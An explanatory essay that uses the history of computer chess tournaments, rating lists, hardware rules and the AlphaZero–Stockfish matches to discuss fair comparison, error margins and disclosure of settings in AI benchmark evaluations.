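# What computer chess tournament rules teach about fair comparison and disclosure in AI evaluations

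## What exactly is compared when a chess program or an AI model gets a score?

In computer chess tournaments, programs play each other. The first world championship took place in Stockholm in 1974, and since the 1980s volunteers have also kept rating lists, which are tables of program strength computed from thousands of test games. Because programmers wanted to win and companies wanted to sell their products, organisers had to decide what counted as a fair comparison. Over fifty years, they wrote their decisions down as rules.

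Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also publish scores. They run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and report the share of tasks it solved. Often the company that built the model also runs the test. In both chess and AI, a results table lists one name beside each score, but the named program is only one of the parts that produced the score.

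### The parts of a tested system

The engine is the program that chooses the moves, and at a tournament it plays with additional resources. An opening book, a stored set of first moves, lets it begin the game without calculating. Endgame tablebases hold the exact outcome of every position with only a few pieces left. The hash table is memory that stores positions the engine has already examined, so it doesn't have to examine them again. The hardware and the time limit determine how much the engine can calculate, and an engine that ponders also calculates during the opponent's turn. At many events, a human operator sits at the board and enters the moves.

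*The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, the organisers' report on that year's event in Vienna, lists what the five entrants for the main title used. Leela Chess Zero ran on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors, and its opening book contained a single move, for White. Komodo Dragon ran on a 64-core AMD processor with 64 GB of memory for its hash table, and its operator, Erdogan Gunes, had made its book by hand. The Baron's book took up about 20 GB. Some of these parts affect playing strength more than others. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, SSDF, reported in 1995 that doubling a computer's clock speed gained about 70 points on the rating scale described below, while doubling the hash table gained about 7.

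An AI score depends on a similar package. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, retry rules and scoring code through which a tester runs the model. The inference budget caps the computation that the model may use to answer, in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), attempts, time or money. A grader then marks the answer. Hardware and time limit in chess correspond fairly closely to the inference budget, and the harness does some of the work of the book, the interface and the operator together. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as

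Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the ability of the model on the date of the test, p the prompting or agent protocol, r the inference budget, j the judge or scoring procedure, and ε noise. The function h itself changes with the benchmark and its version. Costa does not fit the equation to data. It works as a checklist of the things that must stay fixed, or that an analyst must adjust for, before two scores say anything about two models.

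*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much a single part, the harness, can affect a score. The researchers ran coding models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which the model must repair real software. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness that the researchers had written and 34.9% in another, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it inside R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. The two models look about equal in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 leads by 32 percentage points in the minimal harness.

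Chess is easier to score than an AI benchmark because the rules of the game settle who won, while AI testers have to build a grader. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, while 17.1% used another language model as judge. Replacing the judge model can change the scores even when the answers stay the same, a problem that has no real equivalent in chess.

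### Events and rating lists

The World Computer Chess Championship was an event where programs met in one place for a few days and played a few games each to decide a title. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *World Computer Chess Championship*, David Levy, Ben Mittman and Monroe Newborn created it in 1974 after a suggestion from the Soviet programmers of Kaissa, which won the first championship. The International Computer Chess Association, a volunteer organisation now called the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), ran it from 1977. The ICGA announced that the 2024 edition in Santiago de Compostela would be the last, saying that programs had climbed from a rating of 1600 to 3600 and it was "time to declare success".

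The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also awards a title, but its games are spread over months and spectators follow them online. Martin Thoresen started it as the Thoresen Chess Engines Competition, and the chess news site Chessdom later took over running it. Engines qualify through a series of leagues, and the top two play a 100-game final. In the final of Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, the open-source engine Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

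Rating lists award no title. SSDF started the Swedish list in 1984, and its members tested programs in their own homes, at about three minutes a move. The association refused results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. SSDF reported that by the end of 1994, 132 testers had contributed well over 40,000 games, including 5,770 from one tester. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) is based on 162,991 games by 435 computers. The list seems to have stopped since then. In January 2026, John Kominek, who runs engine experiments as a hobby, called it "now-defunct" in *Real engine ELO*, a forum thread started by De Billoëz (2026).

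The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) date from 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, and are still updated. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) thanked six active testers and announced that week's matches. The group keeps separate lists for different speeds of play and for chess variants. It converts its main time limits to the speed of one reference processor so volunteers with different computers can add games to the same table.

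### The Elo formula

Chess ratings follow a method that Arpad Elo devised for human players. It turns the difference D between two ratings into an expected score, the share of the points that one side should take when a win counts one point and a draw half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For equally rated programs, D is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is 0.64, so the stronger program should collect 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Testers observe a score s and solve for the rating difference, D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)).

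The rating formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of games that produced it. SSDF tied its scale to human ratings through several hundred tournament games against people, but later had to lower the whole list more than once, by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000. De Billoëz noted that CCRL's tables rate Stockfish 17.1 near 3800 at blitz speed and near 3600 at a slower pace, and one of the numbers seemed wrong to him. Kominek replied that neither was wrong. The two lists are pools with no games between them, and fast games contain more mistakes, which spreads the same engines' ratings further apart.

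A benchmark's scale can change when a new version replaces an old one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Costa compared the seven systems in his sample that had a value on both versions 1.0 and 1.1. On a logarithmic scale the slope between the versions was 1.206, so a system with twice the horizon of another on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. With only seven systems, the 95% range for the slope was wide, from 1.02 to 1.39. By Costa's estimate, detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems with scores on both versions. When SSDF's testers moved to faster computers, they routinely linked the old and new ratings by playing games between the old machines and the new. They kept the old games in the calculation even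 after the old machines had dropped off the printed list.

### How much luck is in a chess result

Suppose one program wins 25 games of a 100-game match, loses 15 and draws 60. It has scored 55%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 35 points. The error margin depends on how much the results of single games vary. Each game brought 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the average squared distance of these results from the mean of 0.55 is 0.0975. The square root of that, 0.31, is the standard deviation of one game. Dividing it by the square root of 100 gives 0.031, the standard error of the mean. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side captures the true value about 95% of the time, and here that is 6.1 percentage points either way. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the margin is about 43 Elo points and the range runs from roughly −8 to +78. Because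 this range includes zero, the match has not settled which program is stronger.

Draws make such a result more precise because they keep the scores of individual games close to the average. Without any draws, a 55–45 result would have a margin of error of about 68 Elo points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. At the draw rate in this example, a margin of 10 points takes more than 1,800 games.

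SSDF wrote that it had once considered 40 games between two computers a lot, but that two equally strong programs might well finish 28–12 in one series and 12–28 in the next. It printed a 95% range beside every rating and told readers that differences of 10 to 20 points meant nothing. Genius 3.0, running on a 90 MHz Pentium, was rated 2440, with margins of +54 and −49. SSDF added that in a list of 60 computers, about three would fall outside their ranges, and nobody would know which three.

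The 28–12 example is fairly extreme. If two equal programs never drew and all their games were independent, one of them would win by at least that much in about one 40-game series out of sixty, and draws would make it rarer still. But SSDF's games were not fully independent, because programs sometimes repeated an earlier game move for move and the testers counted the repeat. SSDF thought this statistically unimportant because a program is as likely to repeat a win as a loss. That is true of the average score, but a repeated game adds to the count without adding information, so the true margin of error was somewhat larger than the one SSDF printed.

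Another weakness is that the top ratings on a list tend to be too high when they rest on few games. Mephisto Polgar entered in 1989 at 2057, plus or minus 57, after 94 games. After 1,693 games it stood at 1973. SSDF denied that new programs generally start too high and then sink, citing 28 programs it had followed, of which half had gained points and half had lost. It added that most of those that lost points had started with high ratings, which it attributed to chance. A better explanation is that programs at the top after few games are disproportionately those that have been lucky so far, so their ratings tend to fall as they play more, even if the method is sound on average. The same selection effect applies to any new record based on one short test.

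Scores from events with few rounds are far noisier than those already discussed. The ICGA's 2009 rules gave the world championship 11 rounds if more than 12 programs entered, and otherwise had every program play all the others. A parallel championship on identical computers had at least nine rounds. If results vary as much as in the example above, 9 to 11 games leave a margin of error of about 130 to 140 Elo points either way. In Vienna in 2022, each entrant for the main title played only eight games. Komodo Dragon and Leela Chess Zero tied on 5½ points, Ginkgo had 5, and all games among these three were draws. The two leaders were still tied after playoff games, so the organisers used an "Armageddon" game, in which White has six minutes, Black has three, and a draw counts as a win for Black. Komodo Dragon took the title. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships* calls this method unsatisfactory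 for such an important title, and the result is almost no evidence that Komodo Dragon was the stronger program.

A 100-game TCEC final gives better evidence of which program is stronger. Stockfish won the 2026 final 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. If the games are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 7.6 percentage points, so Stockfish's lead is larger than luck would easily explain. But 100 games are not always enough. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero 52–48 in both finals that ended in 2023, with a margin of error of six or seven points, so neither match showed that Stockfish was the stronger program. Shorter stretches can mislead badly. One contributor to the forum thread *TCEC S29 division P started* recalled that the engine Junior once led Fritz 5–0 in a match that ended 12–12.

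Thousands of games narrow the margins of error on the rating lists to 5 to 10 points, but the leaders can still be hard to separate. In one of the CCRL tables that Banks posted, for a variant with shuffled starting positions, Stockfish 18 has 3829 points and Reckless 0.9.0 has 3822, each with a margin of 5 after more than 6,700 games.

### Error margins in AI evaluations

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark. A model that solves 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about plus or minus 3.5 points. A second model that solves 82% is not clearly better on those figures alone, though comparing the two models task by task on the same 500 tasks can detect smaller differences than the separate margins suggest.

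NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report by the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 3.5-point margin applies to the wider population because it allows for chance in which 500 tasks the benchmark includes. For accuracy on those 500 tasks alone, the only remaining variation is between runs of the model. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found pairs that may differ reliably on the fixed set of tasks but not on the wider population. Buyers who want to automate their own work usually care about the wider population.

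Bjarnason and colleagues note that most researchers run each task once. When they ran each of their own configurations ten times, 60,000 attempts in all, an unchanged system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the most likely next token every time, did not remove the variation. Small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests could still make two attempts diverge, often within the first few percent of the text. The models were open-weight and well short of the current frontier, but even the best one's score ranged from 61.8% to 65.0% across single runs.

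A score also depends on how attempts are counted. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. All three figures correctly describe the same model, so readers can't tell which one a table reports unless it states the counting rule.

A natural experiment in *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web applications, also shows how results can vary by chance. Two configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. Most such changes cancel out in a large total but not in small groups of tasks. With a different model, the score on one project fell from 60% to 25%. The remedy is to repeat the runs, and detecting half the difference requires four times as many,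 as in chess. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

CCRL lists each engine's rating, the upper and lower margins, the score, the average strength of the opposition relative to the engine, and the number of games. AI results rarely include this much detail. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an audit of more recent papers that use a language model as judge, found that 45.8% reported any uncertainty, while 91.2% named the judge. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

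There is less data on developers' own announcements. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) examined recent charts from AI companies and evaluators. Many had no error bars, and those that did almost always showed one standard error, often without a label. METR was the only exception Arawjo found. One standard error either way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who takes the bar for a 95% range may see differences that aren't there. Epoch AI, a research group that checks developers' scores on a set of hard science questions, does state its standard error, which is around 2–3 percentage points, or a 95% margin of roughly 4–6 points.

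*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed minimum standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks for the number of runs and a confidence interval or standard error. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with that standard. All three developers had used some form of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals for it, while Anthropic's report on Opus 4 and OpenAI's on o3 did not.

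Missing error margins do more harm when the test settings are missing too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 100,000 published results for the few settings needed to repeat a test, such as the temperature and the limit on output length. At least one was absent for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Part of the gap may arise because the collection draws on leaderboards and shared databases, which can miss details that a developer published elsewhere. Scores from more than one organisation were available for 181 combinations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. That threshold makes no allowance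 for sampling error, and without run counts and settings nobody can tell how many of the 94 differences reflect different harnesses and how many reflect sampling error.

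## Did chess programs have to run on equal hardware?

It depended on the event and the year. For most of its history, the world championship let entrants bring any computer they could get. It capped the number of processor cores once, in 2009, and from 2010 a sister event used identical machines. The rating lists relied on volunteers' own computers, so their organisers had to find a way to use games played on different machines.

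### The open rule

The first championship, in 1974, had no hardware limit. Belle, a chess machine with custom circuits that Ken Thompson had helped to build, won the title in 1980. In 1982 Thompson published a paper showing a strong correlation between computing speed and playing strength. According to *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, his paper accelerated a race for faster machines that the rules did nothing to restrain. Cray Blitz won in 1983 and 1986 on a supercomputer. The race peaked in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, running about 500 purpose-built chess chips in parallel, beat the human world champion, Garry Kasparov.

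At SSDF's 70 rating points per doubling of clock speed, a program running eight times faster gained three doublings, or 210 points. The Elo formula converts that lead to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−210/400)), or 0.77, so the program could expect to score 77 points in 100 games against a copy of itself on the slower machine. SSDF had found the same gain per doubling ten years earlier on much weaker chess computers. It attributed the differences it saw between programs to statistical noise, though some people thought certain programs gained more from speed than others.

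The argument for allowing any hardware is that the title should go to the strongest chess-playing system, whatever it consists of. Getting many processors to work on one position is also a hard programming problem, and an open event rewards those who solve it. The objection is that a team with money or a friendly university can get a higher rating by using faster hardware. For years the ICGA dealt with this by awarding separate titles for different classes of hardware, including microcomputers. A meeting in Maastricht in 2002 abolished the classes. By then, according to the ICGA's *Rules for the 17th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2009), the distinctions between personal computers and supercomputers, and between one processor and several, seemed artificial.

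Faster hardware adds much less to a program's rating today than it did in 1995. In the 2009 forum thread *Leveling The Playing Feild*, Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and its successor, Crafty, estimated that a program needed roughly four times the speed to gain 100 points, or 50 points per doubling. More recently, in the forum thread *Lzero is number 5. engine*, Uski put the difference between 128 and 256 processor cores at one or two points. That estimate was offhand, and extra cores add less than extra clock speed because processors that search in parallel repeat some of each other's work. The leading programs also draw most of their games now, which keeps their scores, and therefore their ratings, close together.

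The 2017 championship in Leiden suggests that even a huge hardware advantage was no longer decisive. *WCCC 2017* (Krabbenbos, van den Herik and Haworth, 2017) lists four entrants: Chiron and Shredder with 32 cores each, Komodo with 60 and Jonny with 2,400. If every doubling of cores had been worth 70 rating points, Jonny's fortyfold advantage over Komodo would have come to about 370 points, enough for a 90% score between equally good programs. Instead, 16 of the 18 games were drawn, and Komodo and Jonny tied for first place with 5 points out of 9. Komodo drew one of its games against Jonny with only 24 cores and a smaller opening book, because its full machine wasn't ready. The two programs then drew five playoff games before Komodo won the sixth and the title.

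Jonny's programmer, Johannes Zwanzger, came to the 2023 event with a cluster of 3,200 cores. *The future of computer chess tournaments*, an account of that event, reports that Jonny drew every game. It also mentions that Jonny's opening book contained only main lines, which probably led to quieter games and made the extra computing power harder to use.

### The eight-core limit of 2009

Rybka won the 2008 championship running on 40 cores. For the next championship, in Pamplona in May 2009, the ICGA limited each entrant to eight cores. It asked for opinions only after announcing the limit. David Levy, the ICGA's president, asked past participants to email him by a Saturday morning and said a simple "I like it" or "I don't like it" would do.

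Many processors present each physical core to the operating system as two logical ones, so the rule's "eight cores" could mean two different things. It was also unclear whether a larger machine could enter with some of its cores switched off. On 10 April, a month before the event and five days before the entry fees doubled, Levy (2009) acknowledged in *Clarification of the 8-cores rule for the WCCC (updated)* that people could interpret the rule differently. His clarification, which went into the final rules almost word for word, allowed a program to use at most eight logical cores, on a machine with one motherboard and no more than four processor sockets. It also allowed a machine with more cores to enter if its operator limited it to eight during play.

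The single-motherboard requirement excluded clusters, or groups of computers linked over a network. Two ordinary four-core PCs linked this way would have broken the rule despite having only eight cores in total. The rule did not limit clock speed, processor model or memory. The ICGA called the rule "somewhat experimental" and added a tournament in Pamplona that had no hardware limits and did not award the world title.

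Supporters of the cap mainly wanted to keep amateurs in the event. In *Maybe you should try single-core next year*, a forum thread from after the tournament, a user called hgm summarised their case. They argued that only two or three teams could ever afford a cluster of a thousand processors, and that a championship with so few entrants would not survive. Buyers of commercial programs didn't own clusters either, so they would benefit more if programmers improved play on a single processor. Several people thought four cores would have been a more sensible limit than eight, since four-core machines were by then the consumer standard.

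Opponents replied that the cap suppressed an important kind of innovation. Brian Richardson, who wrote Tinker, pointed out that using even a few processors well takes an enormous amount of work, and thought programmers should get credit for it as they did for preparing openings. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, objected to setting the limit at eight cores. In ChessBase's *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* (2009), he wrote that a loose limit encourages new ideas and a strict one makes taking part cheaper, but that eight cores did neither. It ruled out clusters of ordinary PCs and pushed teams towards expensive workstations. Rajlich had an interest in the matter, because his team had just spent a year building a cluster, but his argument about cost was good. Spock, who favoured some form of limit, also complained about the price of the winning machines.

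Hyatt went further, arguing that no hardware rule could remove the advantage of having more money. A company could buy a large cluster, run it day and night to prepare an opening book against its rivals, and then bring a modest computer to the tournament. He also thought the ICGA had misunderstood why entries were falling. In his view, amateurs stayed away because of the time and expense of travelling to the event, which a core limit did not reduce.

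The limit didn't change the winner. Rybka scored 8 points out of 9, a point and a half ahead of Deep Sjeng, Shredder and Junior, though the ICGA later disqualified it for copied code. It also won all five of its games in the unlimited tournament, on a cluster of 52 cores. Nor did the limit make the hardware equal. Rybka, Shredder, Junior and Hiarcs had identical eight-core 3.2 GHz Xeon workstations, while The Baron had four cores at 2.0 GHz. The Baron finished seventh, but most of that shouldn't be blamed on its machine, since teams with strong programs also tend to find good hardware.

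The cluster seems to have been an advantage. Rajlich reported a test match in which it won 37 games, drew 25 and lost 2 against a four-core PC running the same program. That converts to a gain of 213 rating points, with a 95% range of roughly 150 to 290. The cluster had 13 times as many cores, or about 3.7 doublings, so it gained about 58 points per doubling, ignoring the differences between its processors. Rajlich expected the gain to fall slightly with more games.

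Any limit also has to be checked, and people couldn't agree on what hardware Rybka had used the year before. Lukas Cimiotti, who built the machine, described five computers with eight cores each. Vincent Diepeveen, the author of the rival program Diep, suspected it was a single 40-core computer whose processors shared one memory, which would have been much more powerful. Hyatt tried to settle the question using the analysis Rybka had displayed during a game against Crafty at another event. Crafty had just captured a queen and only one move recaptured it, yet the display also showed lines beginning with other, senseless moves, at search depths that jumped up and down. He inferred that five computers were each examining their own share of the possible moves without waiting for one another. In his experience this method could never run more than 1.5 times as fast as one computer, so he dismissed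 the gain of about 100 rating points that Rybka's supporters were quoting. Cimiotti himself guessed 80 to 90 points. Outsiders had only the program's own output as evidence, and Hyatt admitted that even this might have been disguised.

### Two titles from 2010

After Pamplona, the ICGA surveyed chess programmers and dropped the cap. ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010) restored the open rule for the main title and added a second title, the World Chess Software Championship. For the software championship, the host organisation lent the computers, and the two machines in each game had to be "so far as is possible" identical in number of cores, processor speed and memory. A single fee let a team enter either event or both. Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the software championship, and an hour and 45 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the open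 event.

Lending the computers solved the problem of checking them and spared teams the cost of a tournament machine, but a rich team could still prepare openings on a cluster at home. When people first suggested equal machines in 2009, Hyatt also pointed out that the organisers would have to choose a type of processor, which would suit some programs better than others. This mattered little at the time because nearly every entrant used ordinary PC processors.

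In 2017 Komodo and Jonny competed on both equal and unequal hardware. Krabbenbos, van den Herik and Haworth (2018) report in *WCSC 2017* that all programs in the software championship ran on the same model of four-core Dell computer. Shredder won with 5 points from six games, and Komodo and Jonny shared second place with 4½. In the open event Jonny had 40 times as many cores as Komodo, and the two tied again. The results show no benefit from the extra cores, though with so few games they could still have been worth a fair number of points.

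Komodo won both the open and the software title in 2016, 2018 and 2019. The two events had different winners in 2017 and 2022, but this could easily have happened by chance rather than because of hardware, since the results were so close. The open event went to playoffs in both years, and so did the 2022 software championship, where Ginkgo and Komodo Dragon had tied on 7 points out of 10.

Hardware had a clearer effect in 2023, in the event meant to exclude it. Each program had an eight-core AMD processor and a GT 710, a very basic graphics card. Stoofvlees, by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, evaluates positions with a neural network that needs a powerful graphics card, and its machine in the open event had four Nvidia RTX 4090s. *The future of computer chess tournaments* acknowledges that the standard computer put Stoofvlees at a disadvantage. Stoofvlees lost one game to Fritz,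 and its operator then took every risk in the second and lost that too. All the other games were drawn, so those two wins gave Fritz the title. Hyatt's objection had become a practical problem, because identical machines are only neutral if the programs use the same parts of them.

### Converting thinking time

Rating list organizers couldn't lend identical machines to dozens of volunteers. SSDF rated each program together with its computer, so Genius 1.0 had separate entries for a faster PC and a slower one. SSDF decided against a stricter standard because PCs with the same processor still differed in memory speed, cache size and motherboard design.

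SSDF was honest about which machine each program ran on, but it left readers to allow for hardware differences when comparing ratings. Hiarcs 2 had won the 1993 world championship in Munich, yet SSDF tested it on 33 MHz computers because half of its PC testers had nothing faster and it reserved the 66 MHz ones for programs it thought stronger. Hiarcs 2 was rated 2208, and SSDF estimated that it would have reached 2250 at most on the faster machines. A reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed this.

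CCRL adjusts the thinking time instead. Under its older rules a tester ran a speed test built into one particular version of Crafty and noted how many seconds it took. The reference computer, with an AMD Athlon processor, needed 48 seconds and played 40 moves in 40 minutes. Other machines got

T = 40 × (seconds taken) / 48

minutes for 40 moves. A computer that took 55 seconds was slower than the reference, so its games got 40 × 55 / 48 = 45.8, or about 46 minutes. The fastest machine on CCRL's internal list at one point took 28 seconds, which comes to about 23 minutes. CCRL has since replaced both the test and the reference. Its main list now uses the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K, as measured with Stockfish 10.

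The conversion matters for the shared table but matters little within a single game. CCRL turns pondering off, so two engines can take turns using one computer, and it normally gives both the same amount of hash memory. SSDF allowed pondering, so a game between PC programs needed two computers.

The conversion is exact only for the program that runs the speed test. Suppose a new computer runs Crafty twice as fast as the reference machine, so the tester halves the time limit. If another engine runs three times as fast on the new computer, it does one and a half times as much work in half the time as it did on the reference machine. At SSDF's old rate, that would add about 40 points to its rating. The rating then depends partly on which computers the volunteers own. The older Crafty test was especially narrow because it ran as a 32-bit program on one core.

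CCRL deliberately lets engines gain rating from using several processors, because it counts that ability as a strength of the engine. Kirill Kryukov, who runs the group's forum, explained that the test makes single-processor engines search a comparable number of positions on any machine. Volunteers also have to apply the formula correctly. One newcomer to the forum had a test time of 35 seconds and calculated a limit of 27 minutes, when the formula gives 29. An error of that size would lower an engine's rating by less than 10 points, even at SSDF's old rate.

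### AlphaZero against Stockfish

None of these methods worked for two programs that needed different kinds of chip. The problem became famous in December 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, and its neural network ran on TPUs, chips that Google designs for such networks. It evaluated about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish, which then used hand-written rules to evaluate positions, got through 70 million a second on ordinary processors and could not use a TPU. DeepMind played a second, much longer match for the full paper a year later.

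| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time limit | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per side, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
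| Lead in rating points | about 100 | about 52 |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports the first match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent a long list of objections to Doggers, who printed it in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad said that the fixed minute per move disabled the code that decides when to spend extra time on a position, which Stockfish's developers had worked on a great deal. He also objected that the version was a year old, ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a hash table much too small for that many threads. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish examined 4.2 billion in a minute, so its one-gigabyte hash table had room for about a quarter of a byte per position. Romstad predicted many more draws under normal conditions.

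He also thought the comparison was one of "apples to orangutans", because AlphaZero used custom hardware that nobody could buy. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected more bluntly that, as he understood it, AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. This confused training with play, since DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, well beyond what a laptop could offer.

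For the second match, DeepMind gave Stockfish the settings and time limit of the 2016 TCEC final, with 44 threads on 44 cores, according to Chess Programming Wiki. Stockfish could now manage its own clock. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, adds that it also had endgame tablebases. These changes met the objections about the time limit, threads and memory. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, addressed the objection about the old version with additional matches against a development version from January 2018. They also tested AlphaZero against a Stockfish variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero had no book and won both sets of matches by a large margin.

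Romstad had been right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead fell from about 100 points to about 52. Treating the games as independent gives 95% ranges of roughly 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The poor settings probably accounted for a good part of the first result. But DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero between the matches, and a longer time limit by itself tends to produce more draws, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the settings.

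AlphaZero and Stockfish still ran on different chips. Silver and colleagues explained that each program used the hardware its developers had designed it for. They likened a first-generation TPU to a Titan V, an Nvidia graphics card, in how fast it runs a neural network, but warned that the two designs aren't directly comparable. Their most useful evidence on this point is a time-odds test, in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time while searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

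Nobody can say how many processor cores equal four TPUs, but the time-odds test doesn't require an exact answer. If AlphaZero's machine was no more than ten times better, the hardware advantage can't explain the result. Testers could use the same approach for AI models with different computing budgets. The test doesn't account for price or address Romstad's complaint that ordinary users couldn't obtain such hardware. It was also run by AlphaZero's developer, on machines outsiders couldn't access.

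### Processors and graphics cards at TCEC

Programmers soon built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's principles that runs on graphics cards anyone can buy. To run games between Leela and engines like Stockfish, TCEC used two computers from 2018, one with many processor cores and the other with graphics cards. The first was the 44-core machine whose settings DeepMind had copied. In 2020 TCEC moved to 88 cores, and for the 2021 final Leela had a server with four Nvidia V100 cards, according to the Leela Chess Zero project's record. Stockfish won that final 56–44. The graphics machine was remote, so TCEC needed a rule for games in which that machine lost its connection.

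To judge whether such a pairing was balanced, supporters often cited the "Leela ratio". Dietrich Kappe, who later worked on Komodo Dragon, devised it when people were posting excited reports that Leela, running on a good graphics card, had crushed Stockfish running on a single processor. He used the search speeds from the AlphaZero match as his standard. According to the 2017 preprint's figures, AlphaZero searched one position for every 875 that Stockfish searched, which counts as a ratio of 1. If Leela searches 40,000 positions a second and Stockfish searches 70 million, Leela has half of AlphaZero's relative speed, so the ratio is 0.5.

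The ratio was useful for describing a test but a poor measure of fairness. It could measure fairness only if DeepMind's choice of machines had been fair, which was the point in dispute. A smaller neural network would also raise the ratio by making Leela faster, with no change in hardware. In *Usefulness of "Leela ratio*, a 2019 thread started by corres, Kai Laskos pointed out that the ratio changes with the time limit and the cache size even on the same computer. Andrew Grant thought it useless for deciding what was balanced. Kappe agreed, called his formula naive and outdated, and said he regretted the name.

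Another contributor proposed matching hardware by cost instead, so that a cheap processor with an expensive graphics card would play against an expensive processor with a cheap card. This would reflect what a buyer can get for the money, but prices vary between countries and change within months, so two tests with the same budget might use quite different machines.

TCEC's choice of hardware seems to have depended heavily on what it could borrow. In *TCEC S24 hardware*, a thread that Domagała started in 2023, John Kominek compiled the machines used in each season. His impression, as an outsider, was that TCEC had essentially been borrowing the recent ones, picking them from a collection owned by a wealthy Stockfish supporter. He didn't suggest that this influenced any result. Still, it is awkward for a sponsor with a favourite engine to supply the hardware when the organisers decide the balance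 between two kinds of chip.

Since Season 23, in 2022, both kinds of engine have run on the same computer, which at first had 52 processor cores. A post in *Further testing Leela-0.32* (Uski and others, 2025), citing TCEC's wiki, lists the latest machine as having two AMD EPYC processors, eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and 768 GB of memory. Sharing a computer ends the argument about separate servers, but the organisers can still favour one type of engine by buying more processors or more graphics cards, because Stockfish doesn't use the graphics cards and Leela depends mainly on them.

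A large shared machine also tends to favour teams that can practise on something similar. During Season 24, a spectator suspected that a new version of the engine Berserk had got worse. Andreas Matthies, who wrote RubiChess, answered that nobody could know, because nobody tests at 104 threads, the number TCEC's machine could run. Romstad had said much the same about Stockfish running on 64 threads in the first AlphaZero match.

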